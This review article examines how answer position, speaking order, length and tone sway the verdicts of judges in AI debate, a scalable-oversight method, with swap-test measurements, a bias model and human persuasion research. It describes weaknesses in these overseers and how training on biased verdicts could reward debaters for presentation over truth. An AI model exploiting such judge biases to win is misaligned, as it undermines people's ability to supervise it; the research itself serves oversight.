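# Position, speaking order, length and tone: how presentation shifts the verdicts of AI debate judges

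## How a debate reaches its judge, and how presentation effects are measured

AI debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks an answer. Supporters hope that a judge who could not have answered the question unaided can still recognise the better of two opposing cases. That requires verdicts to depend on the content of the cases, but judges also react to features unrelated to which answer is right, such as which answer comes first on the page, who speaks last, how long the arguments are and how confident they sound. A presentation effect is a change in the verdict caused by how a case is presented, regardless of its content.

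### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the original game, in which two agents receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each agent towards whatever raises its chance of winning. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, both agents do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

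Their example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may never have thought of the passport but can weigh the point once somebody raises it. The exchange ends when the losing side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The example also shows why the order and number of speeches could matter. If the exchange had stopped one statement earlier, Alice would have won, even though the facts about Alaska and Bali were the same. Irving and colleagues considered the method to have failed if every new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end of a debate, and they proposed to check for this by asking the judge's opinion at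 several points along the way.

In the 2018 proposal, the agents choose their own answers and may even agree. Experimenters usually assign one correct and one incorrect answer instead, so that they can score the verdict. In a typical set-up, from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two language models argue for three rounds about a short story that the judge cannot read. The judge works from a transcript of the speeches. Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer, and win rate is the share in which the judge picks a given debater's answer. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, Khan and colleagues had the debaters swap answers and averaged the win rate over both assignments.

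When developers train models on a judge's verdicts, the verdicts also shape how those models behave. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that judges became more accurate when debaters were trained to win verdicts against copies of themselves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) treats a weak judge's verdict as a reward label for a stronger model's answer, and points out that one of the two possible errors does more harm. Endorsing a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. Similarly, if a judge favours longer speeches, training on its verdicts will teach debaters to speak at greater length.

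In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) described debate as amplifying a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. A judge who drops a bias once a debater exposes it may end up with better answers than any unaided person could give, while one who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed will train debaters to confirm it. They offered this as intuition and argued that only experiments on people could establish how good human judges are. Because language models of the time could not hold a serious debate, Irving and Askell proposed human debaters as stand-ins. Such an experiment is informative only if the experimenters know the right answer but the judge does not, the wrong answer is plausible, and the debaters know more than the judge.

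They also wanted to keep out "tells", signs that someone is lying, such as tone of voice, eye contact and the extra time it takes to construct a plausible falsehood. Showing judges a completed transcript removes some of these but creates other problems. In one informal trial on a question from theoretical computer science, even a layperson who was present during the debate misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater never learned of the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. A transcript also preserves the order, length and wording of the speeches, so most presentation effects can still operate.

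### Three meanings of "order"

Researchers use "order" for three things. The first is the label on an answer, usually A or B. The second is display order, the sequence in which the finished arguments appear on the page, which determines what the judge reads first. The third is speaking order, the sequence in which the debaters wrote their arguments, which determines who could read the other's speech before writing a reply.

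An answer's label and display order usually change together, and the term "answer position" refers to both. In the transcripts of Khan and colleagues, Debater A argues for answer A and always comes first in each round. A judge's preference for answer A may therefore come from the label or from the order. Separating the two effects would require another condition in which answer A keeps its label but its arguments come second.

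Speaking order can affect the outcome of a debate even when the judge cannot tell who spoke when. Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two players, one honest and one lying, claimed different digits and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, an image classifier. The classifier received the positions and values of the revealed pixels but not their order, so it could not favor the last speaker. In games with six pixels, the honest player won 90.4% of the time when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. When the liar did not have to commit to a false digit in advance, the figures were 81.5% and 67.4%. The second player did better because it chose its pixels with more information.

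A debate can have a display order without a speaking order. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, always put Alice's argument before Bob's in the transcript, in both simultaneous and sequential debates. In a simultaneous debate, both debaters write each round knowing only the speeches of earlier rounds. In a sequential debate, the second debater also sees the first debater's speech of the same round.

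The table shows what this changes in a two-round debate. It lists which of the opponent's speeches each debater has read, and can therefore answer, when writing their own.

| Speech | Simultaneous debate | Sequential debate |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, round 1 | none | none |
| Bob, round 1 | none | Alice's first |
| Alice, round 2 | Bob's first | Bob's first |
| Bob, round 2 | Alice's first | Alice's first and second |

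In the simultaneous debate, Alice's and Bob's second speeches both go unanswered. In the sequential debate, only Bob's second speech does, and Bob replies in both rounds while Alice replies only in the second. Adding rounds does not remove this imbalance. Over n rounds, each side in a simultaneous debate can reply n − 1 times, while in a sequential debate the second speaker can reply n times and the first n − 1 times. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, regard the extra reply and the unanswerable last word as an unjustified advantage, and the model judge in their sequential debates did favour the second debater.

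### Swapping, repeating and counting

When a judge prefers one position or one speaker, the cause may lie in the judge or in the arguments. For answer position, a swap test can separate the two. The experimenter takes a finished debate, exchanges the answer positions, and asks for a second verdict. Because the arguments are identical, any systematic shift comes from the judge. This works only if the speeches make sense in either position, so Khan and colleagues kept all mention of A, B and the opponent's name out of the debaters' prompts to avoid speeches that referred to a position. Kenton and colleagues instead generated new debates for the reversed order, so their comparison mixes the effect of position with random variation in the arguments.

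The speeches in a sequential debate can't be swapped, because Bob's reply to Alice's and would make no sense printed first. Carro and colleagues instead alternated which model opened the debate, much as Irving and colleagues had suggested playing two debates so that each agent goes first once. Alternation cancels differences in the debaters' skill, but the second speaker still has the real advantage of having read more before writing. The win rate by speaking order therefore combines any preference the judge has for the last word with any real superiority of better-informed rebuttals.

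Carro and colleagues compared the second debater's wins with what a fair coin would produce over 290 debates, the number held for each pair of models. In 95% of such series, a coin would give the second debater between about 128 and 162 wins. A count above that range is good evidence that the debater's position affects the verdict, but it doesn't show why.

The simplest measure of the effect of answer position is the accuracy gap between the two positions. If a judge is right in 80% of debates when the correct answer is in position A and in 60% when it is in position B, the gap is 20 percentage points. If each position holds the correct answer equally often, this judge picks A in 60% of all debates, the average of 80% (when A is correct) and 40% (when B is correct). Kenton and colleagues report the same kind of information as a mean selected position, with the positions numbered 1 and 2.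 On a balanced set, a judge without a preference scores 1.5, and the judge in the example would score 1.4.

Small samples make such gaps hard to measure precisely. Kenton and colleagues drew 128 questions for each task. If the correct answer appeared in each position 64 times, a 20-point gap on a single task would have a 95% margin of error of about 15 points.

Another measure is the share of verdicts that change in a swap test. A verdict changes when the judge picks a different answer after the swap, which means picking the same slot twice. This share can overstate position bias, because some judges would also give a different verdict if they saw the identical transcript twice. The rate at which this happens is the noise floor. Suppose that every verdict by the judge from the example is an independent draw. In a swap test, 44% of the verdicts change, but 40% also change when the question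 is repeated without a swap. A second judge might have the same two accuracies but no randomness, and a preference for A that always works in the same direction. Repeating the question would then change none of its verdicts, and the swap would change 20%. The two judges have the same accuracy gap, but the swap changes more than twice as many of the first judge's verdicts.

The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. The first judge picks A twice in 32% of the swapped pairs and B twice in 12%. The second judge picks A twice in 20% and never picks B twice. In both cases the difference is 20 points, which equals the accuracy gap. The two match because random changes of mind add equally to both counts and cancel out in the subtraction.

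Few debate experiments report a clean noise floor. Khan and colleagues provide indirect evidence that it is above zero for a model judge whose settings allow random variation. Taking the majority of several verdicts on each debate raised accuracy by about 4 points, which could not happen if every repetition gave the same verdict. Carro and colleagues found that their judge chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of repeated simultaneous trials and 85.9% of sequential ones, but the debaters and their arguments differed between those trials, so the disagreement is not pure noise.

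A choice between A and B also hides shifts in a judge's confidence that are too small to change the verdict. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked human judges for probabilities, mainly so that judges could report low confidence when a debate had not helped them. Probabilities can also reveal smaller effects of presentation. If a judge gives an answer 70% in one position and 55% in the other, the verdict is the same, but the position has clearly affected the judge's confidence.

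### How much accuracy does a bias cost?

A simple model ties these measures together. Let σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to 50%. Then let

P(pick A) = σ(b + s) when A is correct,

P(pick A) = σ(b − s) when B is correct.

The judge's sensitivity to the truth, s, is how strongly the arguments together move the judge towards the correct answer. The judge's position bias, b, is positive when position favours A, whether or not A is right, and zero when position has no effect.

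The two accuracies in the example determine the bias b and the sensitivity s. The judge is right 80% of the time when A is correct, so b + s = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. When B is correct, the judge is right 60% of the time and picks A the other 40%, so b − s = ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41. Half the sum of these values gives b ≈ 0.49, and half the difference gives s ≈ 0.90. The judge's balanced accuracy, the average over the two positions, is 70%. A judge with the same sensitivity and no bias would be right σ(0.90) ≈ 71% of the time.

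A bias that opens a 20-point gap therefore lowers average accuracy by only about one point. The bias towards A adds correct verdicts when A is right and errors when B is right, and these almost cancel over a balanced set. For a small bias, the gap grows in proportion to b, while the loss of average accuracy grows only with the square of b. In the table, s stays at 0.90 and the bias increases.

| Pull of position, b | Accuracy, correct answer in A | Accuracy, correct answer in B | Balanced accuracy |
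|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| 0.49 | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| 1 | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| 2 | 95% | 25% | 60% |

At b = 1, the judge does worse than chance when the correct answer is in B, but its average accuracy has fallen by only four points. An experimenter who randomises positions and reports only mean accuracy could easily miss a bias of this size.

The bias would affect people and models that receive single verdicts. In the original example, a debater who argues for the correct answer from position B loses 40% of the time, compared with 29% before an unbiased judge. If debaters train on these verdicts and take each position equally often, the bias favours neither of them in the long run but adds noise to the rewards. If one role always occupies the same position, training rewards debaters for their role as well as their arguments.

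Real debates differ in difficulty, which a single value of s does not capture. When the arguments overwhelmingly favour one side, for example at s = 3, a pull of 0.49 moves accuracy only between 92% and 97%. When the arguments are evenly balanced (s = 0), the same pull makes the judge pick A 62% of the time. Position therefore changes the verdict mostly in close debates. Irving and colleagues suggested a correction borrowed from the board game Go, where the second player receives extra points to offset the first player's advantage. For a judge who gives probabilities, this amounts to subtracting b before determining the verdict. They noted that the correction requires graded scores and that it is unclear how to ask human judges for them.

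Position bias does not average out in an unbalanced test. The judge from the example scores 80% if the correct answer is always in position A, nine points above an unbiased judge with the same sensitivity, and 60% if it is always in B. Khan and colleagues judged their debates in both orders to counter this problem, but when they used a single order, the correct answer always came first, as Kenton and colleagues learned from private communication.

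A similar distortion arises when one verdict is right more often than the other. If A is the correct answer to 90% of the questions in a test, a judge who ignores the debates and always says A scores 90%. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues, whose judges rule a single proposed answer correct or incorrect, use macro-F1 instead of plain accuracy. Macro-F1 scores each verdict separately, then averages the two scores with equal weight. Each score combines how often the judge is right when giving that verdict with how many of the cases that deserve it the judge finds. The judge who always says A would score about 0.95 for A and zero for B, giving a macro-F1 of 0.47.

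## Which answer is listed first

Khan and colleagues ran the most direct test of answer position in AI debates, using models that were current in late 2023. Their questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and were about science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (the words or word fragments that language models process). They kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and most readers with 45 seconds had got wrong. Each debate set the correct answer against the most plausible wrong one.

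The debaters could read the story and quote from it, and a tool marked every quotation that matched the text. The judge saw only the question, the two answers and a transcript of at most 900 words. Each model judge read every transcript twice, with the answer positions swapped the second time. The swap moved the labels and the speeches together, so the results cannot show whether a judge was reacting to the labels or the speeches.

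GPT-3.5-Turbo showed the largest position bias in every format, including debate. GPT-4-Turbo's bias was about the same size as the human judges'. Khan and colleagues plotted these effects without stating their size, and the plot covers only 47 questions, so a gap of 10 percentage points would amount to about five verdicts. The human judges showed noticeably more position bias when they saw only the question and the two answers. In that condition they were right 60% of the time, compared with 88% after a debate.

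The most extreme case was GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Khan and colleagues had wanted to use its probabilities to measure confidence, but it chose A every time. They also tried using it to select arguments. A debater wrote several drafts of each speech, and the model, which could not see the story, picked the one most likely to convince the judge. GPT-4-Base consistently rated drafts for the wrong answer lower, and Khan and colleagues suspected that position bias was part of the reason. If the drafts for the correct answer are always in position A, a model that favours A will rate them higher even if it cannot tell which answer is correct.

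They also measured GPT-4-Turbo's confidence when a swap reversed its verdict. They expected it to be near 50%, since a verdict that changes for so little reason suggests a toss-up. Average confidence was lower in these cases, but in "25% of the total cases" the model was over 98% confident even though it had reversed its verdict. It is unclear whether "total" means all debates or only those with a reversal. If it means all debates, GPT-4-Turbo reversed its verdict in at least a quarter of them, and the reversals must have gone in both directions almost equally often to leave such a small bias. The second reading, a quarter of the reversals, is more plausible. Under either reading, high confidence did not guarantee that the model's verdict would stay the same after a swap.

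### Model judges outside debate

Most research on position bias studies models that compare two independent answers to a user's question, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge". Neither answer replies to the other, so the results may not carry over exactly to debates, but the swap test works the same way. In one of the first reports, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) counted how often a judge picked the same answer after a swap. They found that most of their judges favoured the first position, some of them strongly. Wang, Li and colleagues described the same problem that year in *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators*. According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), GPT-4 tends to favour the first position and ChatGPT the second. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report that 25% to 50% of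 verdicts in earlier work changed after a swap.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, carried out a much larger study, with 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families and over 150,000 evaluations. The judges compared answers to chatbot questions and software-development tasks. Shi and colleagues used three measures:

- *Repetition stability* is the share of repeated trials in which a judge gives its most frequent verdict on an identical prompt. It checks that apparent position bias is not just randomness.
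- *Position consistency* is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders.
- *Preference fairness* shows which position the judge favours, on a scale from −1 (always the first) to +1 (always the second).

The formula for preference fairness looks more complicated than it is. Suppose that in n swapped pairs a judge picks the first position twice p times and the second position twice r times. Shi and colleagues weight each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs, which gives a raw score of

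r × r/(r + p) − p × p/(r + p).

This equals (r² − p²)/(r + p), which simplifies to r − p. For a judge that must choose one of two answers, rescaling gives (r − p)/n. The first example judge from the previous section, which picks A twice in 32% of pairs and B twice in 12%, scores −0.20.

The bias was not random, and it differed greatly between judges. The same judge could favour the first position on one task and the second on another. The length of the answers had little effect on the bias. The quality gap between them had a much larger effect, and judges were least consistent when the two answers were about equally good.

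Part of this last result comes from how Shi and colleagues measured quality. They calculated each answering model's win rate from the judges' own verdicts, counting every inconsistent pair as half a win, and defined the quality gap as the distance of that rate from one half. If a judge's verdicts are inconsistent in every pair, both models have a win rate of exactly one half and the gap is zero, however much the answers differ in quality. In a two-way choice, the gap can never exceed half the position consistency, so a gap of 0.4 requires a judge that is consistent in at least 80% of pairs. Low consistency and small gaps would therefore go together to some extent even if quality had no effect on bias. Shi and colleagues also found that comparisons on which different judges disagreed were more prone to position bias, and this finding is less affected by the problem.

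### How much of a flip rate is chance?

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (October 2026) directly measured the noise floor, which is how often a judge changes its verdict when the answers are not swapped, in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They tested seven ordinary language models and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing text. Most typed decision models are language models with additional training to produce this output.

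Lukassen and colleagues tested position with 439 pairs of responses to user requests. In each pair, the source dataset marks one response as better. The benchmark they started from always lists the better response first, so they reshuffled the pairs to put it first in only half. Each judge received the original prompt twice and the prompt with the responses swapped once. The "excess" is the share of verdicts that change after the swap minus the share that change when the judge receives the same prompt again.

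Two related judges show why the subtraction matters. Clef is a typed decision model built on the language model Qwen3.8-27B. Swapping the responses changed nearly the same share of verdicts for both, 13.9% for Clef and 14.8% for Qwen. But when given the same prompt again, Qwen changed its verdict about 9% of the time, while Clef never did. Chance can therefore account for more than half of Qwen's flips after a swap, but none of Clef's.

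The table gives results for all seven language models and five of the typed decision models. The last column shows how much a response's share of the verdicts changes when that response moves from one position to the other. Where there are two figures, one is for moving the better response and the other is for moving the worse one.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by swap | Changed by repetition | Excess, points | Accuracy gap, points, and favoured position |
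|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 4% | 37 | 36–42, first |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 5% | 21 | 22–23, first |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15% | 9% | 6 | 6–8, first |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 9% | 6 | 2 or less |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7% | 4% | 3 | 1 or less |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5% | 2% | 3 | 2 or less |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4% | 3% | 1 | 2 or less |
| Tev1 4B (typed) | 24% | 0% | 24 | 17–19, second |
| Solar Decide (typed) | 24% | 10% | 15 | 14–17, first |
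| Clef (typed) | 14% | 0% | 14 | 7–9, second |
| Jev 1.13 (typed) | 10% | 2% | 8 | 5–6, second |
| Perplexity Decider (typed) | 8% | 0% | 8 | 0 |

The five language models from 2026 have far less position bias than the two from 2024. Lukassen and colleagues called an effect a bias only if its whole 95% interval lay above 5 points. By that rule, none of the 2026 language models has a position bias and all eight typed decision models do. The newer language models may still have some bias, however. The intervals for Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 reach 10 and 9 points, so their bias could still exceed 5 points.

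Swapping the responses reverses 8% of Perplexity Decider's verdicts, and chance explains almost none of this. Yet it favours neither position overall, because its reversals go towards the first position about as often as towards the second. An experimenter who compared only its average accuracy in the two positions would therefore miss the effect of order.

The excess can also underestimate the effect of position. Suppose position alone would change a share q of verdicts and chance independently changes a share r. A verdict changed by both ends up where it started, so the swapped verdict differs from the original only when exactly one of them changes it. The excess is then q(1 − 2r). If q is 20% and r is 10%, the excess is 16 percentage points instead of 20. For the judges in the table, the error is at most about a fifth of the effect, but for a judge that changes 40% of its verdicts on repetition,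 the excess would be only a fifth of the effect.

### Other measurements from 2026

Other recent studies found more bias in some fairly new models. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of chatbot questions, and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. If the judge must always pick a winner, the accuracy gap is twice this number.

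Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.038. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.094, or gaps of about 17 and 19 points. Norman and colleagues had predicted that GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reason before they answer, would all score below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, had the highest score, 0.192. Scores also differed widely between models from the same company, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.002 and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.125.

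Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also among the most repeatable judges, with a reliability above 0.95 when Norman and colleagues reran the same comparisons. A developer who tested only whether a judge repeats its verdicts would have rated both highly, but a judge that always picks A would also pass that test.

The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 depend heavily on the material. On MT-Bench it scored a modest 0.041. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on SummEval, a collection of text summaries, and found 908 comparisons in which the swap exposed a bias or another inconsistency. The model picked the second position both times in 794 of them and the first position both times in only one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second position on SummEval, by 273 comparisons to 27, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash favoured it only slightly, by 68 to 38.

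*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found the opposite pattern for GPT-4o-mini. The answer listed first won most of the model's verdicts on 21 of 29 questions, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 2.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the SummEval result because the sample is small and the better answers may have been listed first more often.

These numbers come from comparisons of separate answers, not from debates. In a debate, each side can point out the other's mistakes, which could turn some close comparisons into clear ones. But a capable debater can also make a weak answer look competitive. The low figures for the newest models therefore need to be tested separately on debate transcripts.

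### What produces the bias

One proposed cause is a preference for particular label tokens. A model judge usually gives its verdict as a single token, A or B. It assigns each a probability, which reflects what it learned in training about which letters tend to follow such a text. If A was the more common continuation in the training data, A starts with an advantage unrelated to the arguments. In the simple model of a judge from the previous section, this advantage is part of the position bias b, which the arguments have to overcome.

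GPT-4-Base always chose A, which could reflect an extreme preference for the label or a strong preference for the first argument. Multiple-choice tests provide better evidence of label preference. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2024), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues studied 20 models and traced most of their bias to the option letters. Lukassen and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, one by Sun and colleagues and one by Azizi and colleagues, which found that typed decision models follow an option's name over the definition attached to it. For debates, Liu and colleagues (2024) varied the label and the place on the page independently.

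A different explanation is that most language models use causal attention, meaning that the representation of each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The model therefore processes the first argument without access to the second, but can relate every sentence of the second to the first. Swapping the arguments reverses these roles, so the model performs a different computation on the same words.

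Position encoding, which represents the distance between tokens, adds another asymmetry. In common designs it gives nearby text more weight. The verdict comes at the end of the text, so the argument presented last has an advantage. Causal attention tends to favor the first argument instead, because every later token can draw on the early ones and their influence accumulates.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this account in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*. They changed the model's attention so that it treats the competing texts symmetrically, and the model's judgments no longer depended on the order. This is stronger evidence than a swap test can provide, because it removes the supposed cause and checks whether the effect disappears. Shi and colleagues point out that such methods need access to a model's internals, so outside researchers cannot apply them to closed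 models.

The bias can also come from the software around the model. When a typed decision model gives both options the same probability, the program still has to return one of them. For Tev1, D1 and Solar Decide, it always returned A. Tev1 produced 414 such ties in about 15,000 answers. Lukassen and colleagues excluded these answers because counting them would have made ties look like a bias towards the first position.

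Position changes the verdict mostly in close debates, so a judge that often has to guess should show more bias. Khan and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5-Turbo was more biased because it could not weigh the arguments properly and guessed instead. Their human judges who had no transcript were also more biased, which fits this explanation because they had little else to base a verdict on.

The clearest evidence that less confident verdicts flip more often comes from typed decision models, which give a probability with each verdict. Across most of the bias tests by Lukassen and colleagues, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Lukassen and colleagues also report a result by Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) for order alone. When the two answers changed places, the model Jev reversed 46% of the verdicts it had given with a probability below 0.6,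 but only 3 of the 1,293 it had given with 0.9 or more. Both studies measured confidence on the original prompt, so the result avoids the circularity in Shi and colleagues' measure of quality.

Guessing can't fully explain a systematic lean towards one position, because a judge that guessed without any preference would pick each position equally often. Something like a favoured label or uneven attention must also contribute. GPT-4-Turbo's near-certain reversals show that a judge's stated confidence doesn't always reflect how close the case was.

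It is less clear whether reasoning in writing before the verdict helps. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the scores that judges gave to the same pair in both orders. Without written reasoning, large discrepancies became rarer, although the average discrepancy sometimes grew. But when the judges ranked longer lists, a method with intermediate steps showed the least bias. The lack of written reasoning may therefore contribute to the bias of typed decision models, but Lukassen and colleagues could not separate its effect from those of the models' training and output format.

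### Why the favoured position differs

If causal attention favours earlier text and position encoding favours later text, the balance between them can differ between models and shift with further training. Qwen3.8-27B leans slightly towards the first position. Clef and Perplexity Decider are both built on it, but Clef leans towards the second position and Perplexity Decider towards neither. Some developers now train judges to avoid this bias. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that rewards a judge both for being right and for giving the same verdict whichever answer is listed first.

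The layout of the prompt also matters. Lukassen and colleagues presented the same text to the typed decision models in several layouts. In one, the probability that Solar Decide assigned to a response fell by an average of 12 points when the response moved to second place. In another, which put the question and each response in separate fields, the average change was zero. In the survey, ChatGPT favoured the second position, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model ChatGPT first ran on, strongly favoured the first in Lukassen and colleagues' test. Differences in the prompt, the material and the model version could all have contributed to this discrepancy.

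A correction that helps one judge in one setting may make another judge more biased. Subtracting a fixed advantage for position A would help GPT-4o in Lukassen and colleagues' test but increase the bias of Tev1, which favours position B. Telling the judge to ignore the order is not reliable either, as every prompt in that study did so and all eight typed decision models were still biased. Asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities works whichever position the judge favours, because each response appears once in each position. For the typed decision models, this doubled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

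## First and last words in research on human persuasion

Psychologists studied the order of opposing arguments decades before anyone proposed AI debate. A primacy effect occurs when the side heard first has more influence on the final opinion, and a recency effect when the side heard last does. In most of their experiments, each side presents one case written in advance. The second side can't tailor its case to the first, so it lacks the information advantage of the second speaker in a sequential debate.

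Frederick Lund (1925) gave students arguments for and against several controversial propositions and found that the side presented first had more influence on their final opinion. He called this the "law of primacy in persuasion". Harvey Cromwell (1950) found instead that the second of two opposing speeches changed listeners' attitudes more.

The psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale examined the conflicting findings in *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion* (1957). Their results were mixed too. According to the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*, many studies found primacy effects, others found recency effects, and some found neither. Hovland and Wallace Mandell repeated Lund's experiment and found no consistent advantage for the first side.

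Other chapters looked for conditions that strengthen or weaken the effect. People who had to state an opinion publicly after hearing one side became harder to persuade of the other. Abraham Luchins had people read two contradictory paragraphs about a boy named Jim and asked for their impression of him. The first paragraph influenced their impression more, but a warning against first impressions, or an unrelated task between the paragraphs, weakened or reversed the effect. Unlike a debate judge, who knows that both speakers are trying to win, Luchins's readers had no reason to think that either paragraph came from an advocate.

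### Miller and Campbell's delays

Norman Miller and Donald Campbell (1959) suspected that timing explained the disagreement. They took the transcript of a real lawsuit over a defective vaporizer and, as LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes, rearranged it into two long blocks, one for the plaintiff and one for the defendant. Each block contained that side's witnesses, its cross-examination of the other side's witnesses, and its lawyer's opening and closing speeches. A real trial interleaves these parts.

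Miller and Campbell varied which side participants heard first. Participants heard the second side either immediately after the first or a week later, and gave their opinion either immediately after the second side or a week after that.

The explanation starts from the forgetting curve, Hermann Ebbinghaus's 19th-century finding that people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. A message loses much of its influence in the first week and much less in the second. In an invented example, the first side's influence after t weeks is 0.4 + 0.6 × 2^(−t), and the second side's is 0.2 + 0.8 × 2^(−t). Both start at 1, but the first side's influence levels off at 0.4 and the second side's at 0.2.

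| Delay between the sides | Delay before judgment | Influence of first side | Influence of second side | Result of the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 1.00 | 1.00 | no clear effect |
| none | one week | 0.70 | 0.60 | primacy |
| one week | none | 0.70 | 1.00 | recency |
| one week | one week | 0.55 | 0.60 | no clear effect |

Forgetting alone can explain the recency effect but not primacy, because the older message has always had longer to fade. Explaining primacy requires the further assumption that the first side makes a more lasting impression, which is close to assuming Lund's law. Miller and Campbell also tested what participants remembered, and memory did not account for the changes in opinion. The persuasive effect of a message may therefore fade separately from the memory of its content.

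*Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014) offers some support for this pattern over time beyond this experiment, citing several works in which a recency effect became a primacy effect after a long enough delay.

### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992) offered an account that does not depend on delay. In their belief-adjustment model, a person holds a belief between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true) and adjusts it as evidence arrives:

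new belief = old belief + weight × (strength of evidence − reference point)

When the question is whether a claim is true, the strength of each item of evidence runs from −1 to +1 and the reference point is 0, so every item counts for the claim or against it. The weight depends on how far the belief can still move. It is α × old belief for evidence against the claim and β × (1 − old belief) for evidence in favour. The constants α and β, both between 0 and 1, describe how strongly the person reacts to negative and positive evidence. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that the same piece of disconfirming evidence therefore has more impact on a strong belief than on a weak one.

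Take a person who starts at 0.5, with α and β equal to 1, and who hears two equally strong items on opposite sides.

| Order | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|
| +0.6, then −0.6 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| −0.6, then +0.6 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

The last item has more influence in both orders. The first item moves the belief towards one end of the scale, so the opposing item has more room to move it back.

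The size of the effect follows from a little algebra. Let f be the strength of the favourable item and g the strength of the unfavourable one, both written as positive numbers. The favourable item takes a belief S to S + f(1 − S), and the unfavourable item takes it to S(1 − g). Applying them in the two orders gives

favourable item last: S(1 − g) + f[1 − S(1 − g)]

unfavourable item last: [S + f(1 − S)](1 − g)

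Subtracting the second line from the first cancels every term containing S and leaves f × g. In the example, this is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, the gap between 0.68 and 0.32. Two weak items of strength 0.2 would produce a gap of only 0.04. The model therefore predicts the largest order effects when both sides argue well, whatever the judge believed beforehand.

Order makes no difference if both items point the same way, because each removes a fixed share of the remaining doubt. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) derives this prediction for auditors, who evaluate evidence about a company's accounts one item at a time. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency when items conflicted, and a larger effect when they differed more in strength, as the model predicts. Training people to understand the task did not remove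 the effect.

In this model, extra rounds increase the recency effect. If two debaters alternate and every speech has a strength of 0.6, the gap between the two speaking orders grows from 0.36 after one round to 0.42 after two, and levels off at 0.43. The recency effect persists because each speech overwrites most of the effect of earlier ones. In real debates, later speeches often repeat earlier points, so they are weaker, which would make the gap smaller.

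Another model explains recency as neglect of earlier beliefs. A person who follows Bayes' rule adds up the log-odds contributed by each item, so the order of the items makes no difference. Giving new evidence too much or too little weight does not by itself change that. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* describes people who shrink the log-odds of their existing belief each time before adding the new evidence. Suppose they multiply those log-odds by 0.8 and hear two opposing speeches, each worth 1.5 in log-odds. Starting from an even chance, they end at 0.8 × 1.5 − 1.5 = −0.3, which gives the first speaker's answer a probability of 43% instead of 50%.

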